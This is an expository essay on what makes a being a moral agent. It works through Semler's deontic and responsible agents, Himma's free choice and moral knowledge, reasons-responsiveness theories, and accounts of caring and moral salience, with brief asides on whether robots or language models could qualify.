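# What Makes Something a Moral Agent: Proposed Criteria and How They Can Be Tested

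## What a moral agent is and what a criterion for one must do

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and can be morally responsible for what it does. Ordinary adult humans are the standard example, and the only one that almost nobody disputes. Hurricanes, hammers and newborn babies are not moral agents. Much of everyday life depends on this distinction. For example, someone may want an apology after being knocked over by a neighbour, but not after being knocked over by the wind. Philosophers disagree about what makes a being a moral agent. Some point to free choice and knowledge of right and wrong, others to feeling for other people, to consciousness, or to a place in human practices.

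The disagreement matters most when the candidate is unlike us. *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Jen Semler's 2025 doctoral thesis in philosophy at Oxford, starts with an invented case of this kind. An extraterrestrial called TJ arrives on Earth with no apparent way to leave. TJ speaks English, gets along with people and can change things in the world, but TJ's body is plainly not human, and scientists do not yet understand how it works inside. Before letting TJ roam free, the authorities ask a group of philosophers whether TJ is a moral agent.

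Some people will look at the conversation and say yes, obviously. Others will look at the body and say no, equally obviously. Nobody needs a theory to decide whether a new colleague is a moral agent, but here intuition gives out, and Semler thinks the philosophers would need to know at least two things. One is what moral agency is, including which features a being must have to possess it. The other is whether TJ has those features, which means finding a way to test for them. (Semler adds the question of why anyone should care. The answer affects which roles and decisions people should entrust to TJ, but it has no bearing on whether TJ is a moral agent.)

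Testing for moral agency is difficult because all the evidence so far is behavioural. Suppose TJ passes every behavioural test philosophers can devise, but we then discover that TJ's brain is made of gummy worms, or of tiny people in a control room, or that a magician conjured TJ up last year. We should be able to use a theory of moral agency to decide whether any of these discoveries should change our judgment about whether TJ is a moral agent.

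### Agents, patients and a word with many meanings

Whether TJ can do wrong is a separate question from whether others can wrong TJ. A being that others can wrong, or whose interests count for their own sake, is a moral patient. Haksar's *Agents versus recipients* (1998), part of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral agents, calls such beings "moral recipients" and contrasts Kantian and utilitarian views of how agents and patients overlap. Kantians hold that persons are the only agents and the only patients, so cruelty to a dog is wrong because it may lead to harm to persons. Utilitarians hold that any creature with feelings deserves consideration, which makes many animals patients without making them agents.

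Haksar thinks every moral agent is also a moral patient, unless we use "moral agent" in a weak sense that includes robots and corporations. Semler leaves the question open. If all sentient beings are moral patients and every moral agent must be sentient, then every moral agent is a patient. But the claim that agents must be sentient is disputed, so this argument cannot settle anything about TJ.

The term "moral agent" has also carried several meanings. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025), a journal article that grew out of the thesis, lists some of them. For Haksar, moral agents are subject to moral duties, accountable for their conduct, and open to praise and blame. For Gary Watson, they are people who can act competently in moral matters and who are autonomous and answerable to others. Nomy Arpaly writes about praise and blame without defining moral agency. Her concern is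 moral worth, roughly the credit or discredit a person earns by a particular action. Semler objects that Haksar and Watson never make clear which of their features moral agency requires and which merely accompany it.

A person can be a moral agent in one of these senses but not in another. In one of Semler's examples, a schoolgirl named Suzie punches a classmate. Adults expect her not to hit people and think she has done something wrong when she does, so she is subject to moral standards. But neither ordinary morality nor the law holds her accountable as it would an adult who threw the same punch. Suzie is therefore a moral agent if the phrase means "subject to moral standards", but not if it means "fully accountable".

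This kind of confusion has harmed the debate over whether machines could be moral agents. Behdadi and Munthe (2020) reviewed that debate in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* and concluded that many participants were not discussing the same concept. They doubted that some of the supposed opponents disagreed at all.

### Doing wrong without being to blame

Semler responds by distinguishing two kinds of moral agent. A *deontic* moral agent (from the Greek for duty) is a being whose actions can be morally right or wrong. A *responsible* moral agent is one whom others can properly hold to account and blame for acting wrongly. Every responsible moral agent is also a deontic one, but Semler holds that some beings are only deontic agents. Without a qualifier, "moral agent" normally means the responsible kind.

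A deontic agent must be able to act intentionally, which for Semler means that its conduct comes from beliefs, desires and intentions. This excludes a patch of ice that a pedestrian slips on. A deontic agent also needs moral concepts. A lion acts intentionally when it kills a gazelle, but it does no wrong, because it has no concept of killing as wrong. A responsible agent must also be able to recognise moral reasons as reasons and adjust its conduct to them, and it must have some understanding of why an act is wrong and how one moral reason bears on another.

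The clearest example of a merely deontic agent is Lennie, from John Steinbeck's novel *Of Mice and Men*, an example Semler borrows from the philosopher Michael McKenna. Lennie has a serious cognitive impairment. He accidentally kills animals and, towards the end of the book, a person. He knows, up to a point, that he has done something bad. It seems right to call his actions wrong but not to blame him for them, and it is hard to fit both judgments into a theory with only one kind of moral agent.

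Semler also offers a case about an ordinary adult. Kanav steals a coworker's dog, and we then learn that somebody coerced him. Semler argues that we withdraw the blame but still think the theft was wrong. If a single act can be wrong without being blameworthy, there may be agents whose wrong acts are never blameworthy. This argument is weaker than the one from Lennie. Kanav has every capacity that responsibility requires, so a critic can reply that his act counts as wrong only because he is, in general, a responsible person. Semler answers that it would be odd if a simpler capacity, for moral action, depended on a more sophisticated one that Kanav isn't using. That may be odd, but the critic's claim is that an agent can't have one capacity without the other. Kanav's case can't settle this, so Semler's argument rests mostly on Lennie and on children.

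Another way to resist the distinction is to say that children and people like Lennie are simply responsible to a lesser degree. Semler agrees that responsibility comes in degrees but denies that openness to moral evaluation does. On this view, it makes no sense to call someone partly the sort of being whose actions can be right or wrong, even though an action can be partly right. That seems a little too neat. Children acquire moral concepts gradually, and if those concepts make their actions open to evaluation, there ought to be a period of childhood when their actions are only somewhat open to it. Semler can treat this as vagueness about where the boundary lies, but in an actual four-year-old it would be hard to tell such vagueness from a difference in degree.

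Adults say that children have done wrong even when the children are out of earshot, and they make the same judgment about people whom no moral teaching will help. These judgments favour Semler's position over that of a sceptic, who might say instead that calling a child's act wrong is only a way of teaching the child.

### How much must a moral agent be able to do?

Semler describes a toddler who shares his toys only because sharing gets him playmates. If refusing to share got him more playtime, he would refuse. In Semler's view, the boy follows a moral norm but is not a moral agent of either kind, because morality plays no part in what motivates him. Some other accounts of moral agency require less.

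Haksar distinguishes three strengths that the requirement can have:

- On the weakest, it is enough that a being can conform to some of morality's external rules, such as those against killing and stealing, whatever its motive. The toddler could qualify.
- On the middle one, it is enough that the being can act from an altruistic impulse.
- On the strongest, which is Kant's, it must be able to rise above its feelings and act for the sake of the moral law.

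In *The inner life and the Kantian view* (1998), a later part of the same Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Haksar contrasts altruism with duty by imagining that members of your family rescue you from a burning house. Haksar suggests that you would think better of them for acting out of affection than out of a sense of duty. Kantians reply that a rescue from affection, however lovable, is not at that moment an exercise of moral agency, because having warm feelings is partly luck. Kantians can still give some credit for the past if the rescuers once worked at becoming affectionate because they thought they ought to.

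Haksar then supposes that the rescuers are badly tempted to run but resist out of love, with no thought of duty. This seems to be a serious problem for the strict Kantian, because the rescuers show the very struggle and effort of will that the Kantian wanted to credit. They lack only the thought of the moral law, and it isn't clear why that should matter so much.

The weak requirement also has some support, since people make moral demands on things that could never meet the strong one. Haksar's *Collectives and moral agency* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of claiming that the International Monetary Fund ought to do more for poorer countries. Nobody supposes that the Fund has an inner life in which it struggles with temptation. Similarly, we tell a child of two that it ought not to kill, and may even punish it if that does some good. But we don't think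 the child *deserves* to suffer, as many people think Stalin did. Haksar concludes that only part of our moral thinking presupposes agents of the Kantian kind, chiefly the part about what people deserve.

Whether that two-year-old counts as a moral agent depends on the standard. Nailer (2022), in *Moral Agency*, a master's thesis from the University of Adelaide, treats moral agency as a set of abilities that let someone act in ways that warrant certain responses. For thinking well or badly of someone to be warranted, Nailer requires only that they have desires about other people's mental states, which the thesis tentatively dates to around 18 months. For expecting them to justify their conduct and improve their character, Nailer requires that they can guide themselves by moral reasons, which the thesis dates to three and a half at the earliest. A typical two-year-old therefore meets Nailer's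 basic standard for moral agency but not the one that requires guidance by moral reasons. The child may also pass Haksar's weakest test but fails Kant's, and Semler does not count toddlers even as deontic agents.

People disagree partly about what toddlers can do, but much of the disagreement is about what "moral agent" should mean. Haksar makes the same point about robots. One person may deny that a robot is a moral agent because it has no inner life. Another may disagree about the facts, saying that a sophisticated enough robot would have one, or about the meaning of the term, saying that a moral agent doesn't need one.

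### What a criterion has to do

Proposals about moral agency usually come as lists of conditions, and the kind of condition matters a great deal. A *necessary* condition is one that a thing cannot do without. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of water and oxygen, without which there would be no human life. A *sufficient* condition is enough by itself. Some conditions are both necessary and sufficient, such as being born within the sound of Bow Bells, which by the traditional definition is true of all Cockneys and no one else. Conditions are *jointly sufficient* when they are enough together, even if none is enough alone. Swartz (1997) points out in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions* that necessary conditions need not be jointly sufficient. Air and water are both necessary for human life, but a person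 who has both and no food will still starve.

The philosopher Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, reports a widespread view that two capacities are necessary and jointly sufficient for moral agency: freely choosing one's acts and knowing right from wrong. That is a bold claim. If it is true and TJ has both capacities, the inquiry is over, and nobody may add a further demand for, say, sympathy. Semler is more cautious about the four capacities in the thesis, calling them necessary and expressly declining to call them jointly sufficient. With a list like that, the philosophers could rule TJ out but never quite rule TJ in. (The caution sits awkwardly with an earlier chapter, where Semler argues that a robot with all four capacities would qualify as a moral agent.)

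Criteria can also be either constitutive or evidential. A *constitutive* criterion is part of what being a moral agent consists in, as infection with the influenza virus is part of what having flu consists in. An *evidential* criterion is a sign that makes moral agency more likely without being part of it, as a fever is a sign of flu. People who agree on a list of criteria can still disagree about which kind each one is. Behdadi and Munthe describe one camp that takes certain kinds of behaviour to be all that moral agency requires, and another that takes the same behaviour as only an indicator of something internal.

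Semler requires a criterion to be relevant to moral agency, which rules out "has two eyes". It also rules out "is human", unless someone can say what about being human matters, because otherwise we would be deciding TJ's case before examining TJ. Semler also wants a criterion to be testable in principle, even if no good test exists yet. This requirement is more debatable. It makes sense if the aim is to reach a decision about TJ, but an untestable criterion isn't necessarily false. Semler concedes that if moral agency has a necessary component that nobody can observe, we could never use this method to find out whether a stranger has it, but adds that no rival method would do better.

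### Reading criteria off adult humans

Ordinary adults are the only uncontroversial example of moral agents, so they are the natural starting point for criteria. Any account that excludes them is mistaken. But a single example is a poor basis for generalising, and Semler gives three warnings about doing so.

What is enough for moral agency in humans may not be necessary for it in other beings, though the two are easy to confuse. Adult humans are conscious of themselves and can think about their own thinking, and perhaps those abilities help to make us moral agents. But that wouldn't show that every moral agent needs them, any more than birds show that flight requires feathers, so that claim would need a separate argument.

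People also confuse moral agency with traits that merely accompany it. Guilt and sympathy may be part of the concept, but the fact that they accompany moral agency in most of the people we know doesn't show this. Two traits can reliably occur together in one species because they have a common cause, or because one helps in acquiring the other. It would help to find a case where one trait occurs without the other, which is one reason philosophers are so interested in unusual minds.

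The last warning is against assuming that all moral agents are alike. There may be several kinds of moral agent, as in Semler's own division into deontic and responsible agents, or several ways of becoming one. TJ might grasp moral reasons perfectly well through a process that no human brain uses. A panel that looked for a human conscience in TJ and didn't find one could not conclude from that alone that TJ isn't a moral agent.

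## The view that moral agency is free choice guided by moral reasons

Kenneth Himma's view that a moral agent must be able to choose freely and know right from wrong is the closest thing this debate has to a default answer. Each requirement is included because it excludes certain people from moral agency.

The requirement of free choice excludes people who can't help what they do. In Himma's example, A injects B with a drug that makes B so angry that B is helpless to resist. Himma explains this case by saying that a free agent must at least be the direct cause of its own behaviour. That can't be the whole explanation, because if B punches someone, B's anger is still the direct cause and the drug is one step further back. B seems to be excused because B is helpless to resist the anger.

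The demand for knowledge leaves out people with, for example, a psychosis that stops them from understanding the moral character of their behaviour. Himma divides this knowledge into four abilities. The agent must understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible". It must grasp basic principles, such as the one against intentionally harming people who have done nothing to warrant it. It must be able to pick out the facts that bring a principle into play, so that it sees what pointing a loaded gun at someone's head has to do with the rule. And it must get the textbook cases right, such as setting fire to a person. (Himma adds that all this presupposes consciousness, which Semler denies.)

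These are capacities, so an agent need not be using them at every moment. A man who forgets his daughter's recital is still a moral agent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* discusses whether people must be aware that they are doing wrong to be blameworthy, or need only be capable of such awareness. Philosophers disagree on this question, but their dispute is about blame for particular acts rather than about who is a moral agent.

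Himma's two conditions, however, do not require moral knowledge to affect choice. A man could learn his town's moral rules the way a tourist learns which fork to use, judge perfectly what they require, and choose freely, without the rules ever affecting what he chooses. The two conditions seem to count him as a moral agent, and perhaps they should, since most of us would blame him. But a moral agent is meant to be able to act *for* moral reasons, and the conditions do not ensure that he can. More developed versions of the view try to connect the knowledge with the choice.

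### Stepping back from an impulse

Kantians connect free choice with moral reasons through a single ability, the ability to reflect on our impulses. Suppose a cashier gives you twenty dollars too much in change, and you feel an impulse to keep the money and leave. Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, points out that you can turn your attention to that impulse, and that once you do, it no longer simply moves you. She writes, "Now the impulse doesn't dominate me and now I have a problem." The problem is whether to act on the impulse. You need a reason to decide, and wanting the money can't be enough, because you are asking whether to act on that want.

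Kant had a test for whether something could be a good enough reason: could you will that everybody act on the same principle? So on the Kantian picture, freedom is the distance you get by stepping back, and moral knowledge is what you use to answer the question that then comes up. (Korsgaard thinks that other animals never face this question.)

This view is easy to confuse with Harry Frankfurt's theory that free will is a kind of harmony between your desires and your desires *about* your desires. The reluctant addict lacks that harmony because he wants the drug but wants not to want it. Williams (2017), in *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment*, thinks the objections to this theory are decisive. I may wish that I didn't want to spite my ex-lover, but if I do it, I am still responsible. Williams also endorses Gary Watson's complaint that people making up their minds usually ask what is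 most worth doing, not which of their desires they want to win. Korsgaard's reflective agent does get to the question of what is worth doing, since it is looking for a reason, but it first examines its own impulses, and Watson's point suggests that people mostly skip this step.

Stepping back doesn't guarantee a moral answer either. Someone in a family feud can step back, think hard and conclude that revenge is a good reason to act. Kantians argue that reflection, carried far enough, leads to morality. Whether or not they are right, the ability to step back is not the same as the ability to recognise a moral reason.

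### The power to grasp reasons and the power to act on them

In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), R. Jay Wallace asks when it is fair to hold someone responsible. According to Williams, Wallace answers that it is fair only if the person can grasp and apply moral reasons and can control their behaviour by them. Someone who breaks a promise for personal gain has both abilities, but a kleptomaniac who steals under compulsion lacks the second, at least where stealing is concerned.

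Wallace calls a case like the kleptomaniac's an exemption, which he distinguishes from an excuse. If I drop your valuable vase to catch a man who is fainting towards the fireplace, I have an excuse. My powers are intact, and I did nothing wrong. It is mostly exemptions that matter for whether someone is a moral agent.

Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, make a similar division between cognitive and volitional capacities, which they consider equally important. They also consider the agent's situation, which they think moral philosophers, unlike criminal lawyers, tend to neglect. Blame presupposes that the person had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. This helps with the case of Kanav, who stole a coworker's dog under coercion. Both of his capacities were intact, but he lacked a fair opportunity because of his situation.

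Wallace holds that grasping and applying moral reasons is an ordinary ability, which people who sometimes fail to act well still have so long as they regularly succeed. Similarly, a woman who speaks good Italian still has that ability on an evening when she is too exhausted to find a word. Critics ask how her general ability makes it fair to blame her if she could not have found the word just then. Wallace replies that we exempt people because of damage to their general powers, not because something caused them to fail on a given occasion. This reply may look stubborn to Williams, and Wallace himself admits that he largely takes the notion of a general power for granted.

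### Reasons-responsiveness, step by step

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza try to spell the notion out in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Their theory begins with a claim about what kind of control matters. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) imagines steering his car to the right when, unknown to him, the steering is broken and the car would have gone right whatever he did. He still guides the car, as he wouldn't if a sneeze had made him jerk the wheel. He calls this *guidance control*. He lacks *regulative control*, the power to make things go differently, but he argues that moral responsibility doesn't require it.

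One could object that the driver might at least have tried to turn left. Fischer accepts this and turns to a kind of case that Frankfurt invented. Jones does something for his own reasons while a second man, Black, stands ready to interfere with Jones's deliberation at the first sign of reluctance, but never has to. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a dilemma that critics raise. If Black relies on a sign that causally ensures what Jones will do, people who think determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't ensure what Jones will do, perhaps he could have done otherwise. Fischer thinks there are other ways to show that responsibility doesn't require the ability to do otherwise, so his theory doesn't depend on this case.

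To find out whether someone had guidance control over an act, we go through four steps:

1. Identify the kind of process that actually produced the act, such as ordinary practical reasoning. Fischer and Ravizza call this the "mechanism", though Fischer says he just means the *way* the act came about. Keep it the same throughout.
2. Imagine circumstances in which there is sufficient reason to act differently. Would the agent, using the same process, recognise those reasons in an understandable pattern, and would some of them be moral reasons? This is *receptivity*.
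3. Look for at least one such circumstance in which the agent would also act differently, for that reason. This is *reactivity*.
4. Check that the process is the agent's own, and not the work of a hypnotist or a secret brain implant.

The two middle steps set very different standards. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, illustrate receptivity with a $50 ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic. Suppose you buy it, but would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to. Suppose also that you would *not* have seen a price of $6 million as a sufficient reason. Unless you can explain this, you don't seem to understand what is wrong with paying $5 million. Receptivity therefore requires a pattern, whereas reactivity requires only a single possible success.

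Fischer and Ravizza justify the low standard by saying that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a process that can react to any reason to do otherwise can react to all of them. Their theory requires an agent to recognise some moral reasons, but the one reason the agent would act on doesn't have to be moral. So a person who recognised every moral reason but would only ever act for cash could meet the standard. The theory can treat this person as able to act for moral reasons only if being able to react to cash shows that a person can react to any reason. That is a strange claim about people, and Todd and Tognazzini note that many commentators have criticised it.

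### A broken promise

*Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) applies the theory to two friends who leave you stranded at the airport. Marcia promises to pick you up, but she has been depressed and has trouble getting off the couch. On a later trip, Thomas makes the same promise and breaks it because one of his favourite films is on television.

Marcia's failure came from her practical reasoning in its depressed state, so we keep that process the same. She is receptive, because she admits that she had sufficient reason to come and that she saw it at the time. She also says that she has been failing all her friends lately, which suggests a pattern. She would plausibly have got up if a credible caller had offered her $1,000,000 to leave her apartment for an hour, or if she had smelled smoke and realised that the building was on fire, so she is reactive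 too. Marcia therefore passes, which makes her at least somewhat responsible, assuming she meets the other conditions. Thomas passes in the same way.

I doubt the million dollars would reassure many people, because it shows that Marcia could get off the couch despite her depression, but not that she could have done so for a friend. The fire is even less convincing, since panic may move people through a process other than deliberation, and then we are no longer testing the same process. Alfred Mele has argued that the theory's reactivity condition is inadequate, and *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) discusses his objection. Michael McKenna would require success in more than one possible case, though not across a pattern as broad as the one required for receptivity.

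Coates and Swenson don't take a side on where the minimum should be. They focus on why Thomas is more to blame than Marcia, which they explain by how much would have to change for each of them to act well. Thomas would have acted well if the film had been slightly duller or he had felt slightly less lazy, while Marcia would have needed something like the fire or the phone call. This explanation also helps with the worry about cash, though they don't mention it. A duller film gives Thomas no new reason to go to the airport, so in that case he goes because he promised. That is much better evidence that he can act on a moral reason than anything he would do for a million dollars.

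Coates and Swenson treat differences in receptivity the same way. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, each rob a convenience store. Noticing a security camera would have deterred either of them, so they are about equally reactive in this respect. But a teenager is usually less able to appreciate the moral reasons against robbery, and Coates and Swenson think this makes Alexandra less responsible.

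Todd and Tognazzini imagine a man called Tony, who slaps you to amuse his friend and is blind to just one reason, your pain. He can recognise anyone else's pain, such as Jessica's, as a reason not to slap them. Fischer and Ravizza don't require a perfect pattern of recognising reasons, so Tony seems to pass their test. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason that he could not have seen. Fischer and Ravizza could say instead that Tony's pattern is too bizarre to count, but then he wouldn't be responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he knows what is wrong with that. Todd and Tognazzini prefer to add a condition that the process must be able to recognise the reason that was actually present.

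The new condition works for Tony, but it has the unwelcome result of excusing a man raised among racists who truly can't see another person's suffering as a reason to stop. Susan Wolf accepts something close to this. She argues that people aren't responsible for their resulting actions if they have absorbed repellent values so thoroughly that they can't appreciate reasons to act differently. Williams replies that being impervious to such reasons could just as easily be a deep-seated vice, which would make it more blameworthy. He also doubts that we can often be sure someone is unable to appreciate these reasons, since an appeal to fairness or compassion might still persuade them.

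I think this argument is mostly about blame for particular acts. Whether or not Tony is to blame for the slap, he is obviously a moral agent, because he responds to moral reasons nearly everywhere else. But if we keep adding blind spots, at some point he will stop being a moral agent, and the theory gives us no way to say when. Fischer and Ravizza say that how much regularity to require is "a matter of judgment".

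### Acts that nobody thinks about

None of these theories explains much about how an agent comes to notice a reason. Two people at a dinner hear a joke at another guest's expense. Only one of them notices the guest go quiet, though both could explain why humiliating people is wrong. Calling the first diner more receptive doesn't explain the difference, and Himma's third ability, picking out the morally relevant facts, names the skill without explaining how it works. Korsgaard's stepping back can't help the second diner, who doesn't realize there is anything to step back and think about.

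A related problem is that people do most things without reflecting on them. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that fast, unconscious intuitions cause most moral judgments, and that conscious reasoning mainly supplies justifications afterwards. In an earlier study by Haidt and colleagues, participants tended to judge supposedly harmless violations of taboos, such as incest, to be wrong even when they couldn't give a reason. As Setman (2022) points out in *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks*, if responding to a reason means consciously weighing it, and Haidt is right, then people are not responsible for much of what they do.

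A Kantian can answer that moral agency requires only the capacity to reflect, which most adults have even if they rarely use it. This is a fair answer, but it would be less reassuring if people mainly make up excuses for what they were going to do anyway when they do reflect.

Fischer and Ravizza have a better reply, because they never required conscious deliberation. In their view, an agent can recognise a reason without weighing it. A driver might brake for a pedestrian before thinking about it, but she wouldn't have braked for a shadow, and she would have braked harder for someone closer. Her behaviour changes appropriately when the reasons change and the process stays the same, which is what the test requires.

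Peter Railton argues that intuition can be this reliable, and Setman explains part of the case for this with experiments on rats. A rat that has only learned to associate pressing a lever with a good feeling will keep pressing it when it is no longer hungry, while a rat that has learned that the lever produces food can stop. The second kind of learning builds a model of what leads to what, and it needn't be conscious. If some human intuitions come from this kind of learning, they can adjust when the reasons change.

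Joshua Greene objects that such learning is only as good as the information it draws on. Someone who knows a racial group mainly through news reports about violent crime may learn very efficiently from those reports and still end up with a badly mistaken gut feeling about the group.

Setman illustrates the difficulty of assigning blame with the example of Judie, who hires a candidate with a white-sounding name over a better-qualified black candidate because of a bias she doesn't know she has. The natural response is that she should have known, since information about implicit bias is now easy to find, and that she could have removed the names from the résumés. But if something beyond her control explains why she didn't, she has an excuse. If the explanation is something she could have overcome, such as laziness, we have to ask why she didn't overcome that, and so on. Setman admits that only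 a philosopher could worry about this, and that people would have very little patience with anyone who tried it as an excuse. Still, it is a real problem for a theory that bases blame on what the agent was able to do.

Setman's solution comes from Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit. In their view, how well people respond to reasons depends partly on their own sensitivity to reasons and partly on the extra care they take because they know others expect better. Blame therefore helps give people the capacity to respond to reasons. A factor counts as an excuse only if there is little hope that holding people responsible would counteract it. By this standard, a driver who fails to stop because of a heart attack has an excuse and Judie doesn't, which is a sensible result.

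I'm less sure that it shows Judie could have done better at the time. If she didn't think about what anyone would say as she read the résumés, blaming her afterwards may well improve her next decision, but it couldn't have helped with this one. Setman insists that the view isn't just about good consequences, because blame builds the capacity that makes it fair to expect things of people. But that seems to be a reason for having the practice of blame, and it may not show that Judie herself deserves to be blamed.

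Under this proposal, moral ability also depends partly on an agent's surroundings. Williams points out that many people behave decently under decent institutions, then betray or kill their neighbours when those institutions collapse. They may have been able to resist, or their ability to resist may have depended on other people being ready to object. If it did, that ability can't independently justify holding them responsible.

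Nailer avoids much of the difficulty by requiring less for blame. If blaming Judie means only thinking badly of her, and not punishing her or demanding that she justify herself, Nailer thinks she must have acted from good or ill will but need not have had control over what she did. This simplifies many cases, but perhaps not Judie's, since a bias she doesn't know about, and might be horrified to discover, is not very clear evidence of ill will.

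## The view that a moral agent must be attuned to what matters

Some philosophers think that a moral agent must be attuned to significance, that is, it must have a standing readiness to notice what matters in a situation and to respond to it as mattering. They think that knowing the rules can't replace this readiness. For example, two people who hear a cruel joke at dinner may both know that it is wrong to humiliate people, but only one of them may notice that a guest has gone quiet.

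This can amount to any of three claims:

- *Mattering*: things matter to the agent. It cares how they turn out, and doesn't just have goals.
- *Noticing*: the agent picks out what matters morally in its situation.
- *Being moved*: what the agent picks out leads it to act, even if it never works out that it ought to.

You can accept one of these without the others. A walk matters a great deal to a dog that has no idea what matters morally, and a con man may see at once that a widow is lonely without any desire to be kind to her.

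### Things matter to the agent

In *The Concept of a Person* (*Philosophical Papers*, 1985), Charles Taylor asks which capacities underlie the moral status of persons. He lists a sense of self, a notion of the past and the future, and the ability to hold values, make choices and adopt life plans. All of these require a person to have their own point of view, from which they make choices.

Taylor thinks that an agent is first of all a being for whom things have significance. He is arguing against the view that agents are strategic calculators, which represent the world and work out how to get what they want. On that view, people differ from other animals mainly in being better at it. Taylor thinks that what sets people apart is that things like shame and dignity can matter to them, and that no improvement in planning would make such things matter. However well a guided missile corrects its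 course, for example, only the people who launched it care whether it hits.

In *Emotions and Motivation*, Bennett Helm tries to make the vague word "matters" precise. For something to matter to you, or to have *import*, as he puts it, it must be worthy of your attention and action. You don't care about having a clean house if you rarely notice when it gets dirty, or if you notice and never do anything about it. Many philosophers think of a desire as simply a state that gets a creature to change the world to fit that state. By that definition, a chess program desires checkmate. Helm denies that it does, because winning isn't worth anything to the program.

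Suppose your children track mud across the floor and you get angry with them. The children are the target of your anger, but Helm calls a clean house its *focus*, the thing you care about that explains why the mud could offend you. Your anger also commits you to other emotions with the same focus. You should worry about whether you can clean up before your dinner guests arrive, and feel relieved if you do and embarrassed if you don't. If you wouldn't feel any of this, your anger was unwarranted. For Helm, a clean house matters to you when your emotions form a pattern like this, in which each makes sense in light of the others.

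In a review of Helm's 2001 book *Emotional Reason*, Tillmann Vierkant points out that emotions on Helm's account both respond to import and create it. Helm doesn't think this is viciously circular, because neither the emotions nor the import comes first. A single outburst can still be a mistake if it doesn't fit the rest of the person's pattern of emotions.

There is some evidence that people need emotions like these to run their lives. Helm describes the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work on patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex. Their personalities often change dramatically, but they tend to do no worse on standard IQ tests. Damasio traces the changes to a loss of emotional responsiveness. He thinks emotions speed up reasoning by quickly marking options as good or bad. Helm thinks they do more, because a signal that makes a response more likely isn't yet a reason for it.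 These cases don't settle that dispute, but they do cast doubt on the idea that being good at calculation is enough to make someone an agent.

John Haugeland applied a similar idea to machines in 1979, when he wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, explains his reasoning with one of his own anecdotes. A friend kept a white rat that followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened it, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that she might have crushed it by moving. She very sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded.

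German has several words for "sheepish", with connotations of being simple, stupid or bashful. To choose the right one when a woman is described as sheepish, a translator has to see that she is embarrassed. Haugeland thought that only a being with a sense of itself, and of how events can compromise it, could understand her embarrassment.

This test has become less useful. Joseph Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, accepts that today's language models can do the kinds of things with language that defeated the programs Haugeland was writing about, but still denies that they understand what they write, on the grounds that they don't care about anything. This position is consistent, but it means we can't find out whether a machine cares about anything by having it translate the story about the rat.

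Haugeland also had a reason for thinking that caring matters to morality. In a 2006 interview, Pagondiotis and Haugeland's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, he says that someone who didn't give a damn about conflicts between theory and observation couldn't be a scientist, because nothing would drive them to resolve those conflicts. Morality seems similar, since a being that didn't care whether it had treated anyone badly could follow every rule it had learned but would have no reason of its own to reconsider a rule that was hurting people. Haugeland thinks people can distinguish what they ought to do from what others have told them to do. He is confident that computers can't, though in the interview he mostly asserts this. He also dismisses, without much argument, the suggestion that a person who refuses an order on grounds of conscience is only following a higher-priority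 rule, calling it "absurd, and even vile".

Being a moral agent clearly takes more than having things matter to you. Helm contrasts the chess computer with a dog that wants to go out because it values the fresh air, and the dog isn't a moral agent. It is harder to say whether things must matter to a moral agent at all. Marcia, the depressed friend who left you at the airport, might feel nothing one day and say that nothing matters, but still drive to the airport because she promised. She would seem to be acting for a moral reason, and a Kantian might call this an unusually pure example.

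Helm could reply that the promise does matter to Marcia, and that she would feel guilty if she stayed at home. But if she wouldn't feel guilty either, Helm would have to say that she was merely pursuing a goal, like the chess program, which is hard to believe. He could avoid this conclusion because he counts judgments as well as emotions among the ways things have import for people. If judging that a promise is worth keeping is a way for it to matter, Marcia is no counterexample. But the requirement then demands much less than a whole pattern of emotions, and it is no longer obvious that a Kantian would disagree with it.

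### The agent notices what matters morally

John McDowell compares virtue to perception. Vigani (2019) explains in *Virtuous Construal* that, on this view, a virtuous person sees situations in a distinctive way, and how she sees them explains what she does. Suppose a kind person is on her way to a party when a friend calls in distress. She sees her friend's distress as what matters and doesn't weigh it against the fun she would have at the party.

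McDowell goes further and holds that for a virtuous person the party is "silenced", meaning that she doesn't count it as a reason at all. Haug (2022) explains in *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* that McDowell thinks we need this claim to distinguish virtue from self-control, which someone shows by staying with the friend while longing to leave. Vigani defends silencing against critics who find it unrealistic. But even if it is a good account of virtue, it would be a poor condition on moral agency, since most moral agents would still count the party as a reason to leave. Only the more modest idea that an agent must be able to see the friend's distress as calling for a response carries over to moral agency.

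Barbara Herman defends a Kantian version of this idea. You can't apply Kant's test to a plan until you have described what you are doing. A man who borrows money he doesn't intend to repay could describe his plan as "asking a friend for help", and it would pass. He must already see that the deception needs testing. In her 1993 book *The Practice of Moral Judgment*, Herman calls the knowledge he needs *rules of moral salience*. People acquire these rules growing up, and learn from them which features of a situation call for moral attention, such as the fact that someone will get hurt or is relying on what you say. They must still use moral reasoning to work out what is right.

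In a pair of lectures titled *Moral Literacy*, Herman (1997) describes a broader skill that she compares to literacy. Someone who can name and date the great nineteenth-century operas but can't hear the difference between Mozart and Verdi isn't musically literate. Similarly, moral literacy is a learned capacity to acquire and use moral knowledge, and a person could know many moral facts but lack this capacity.

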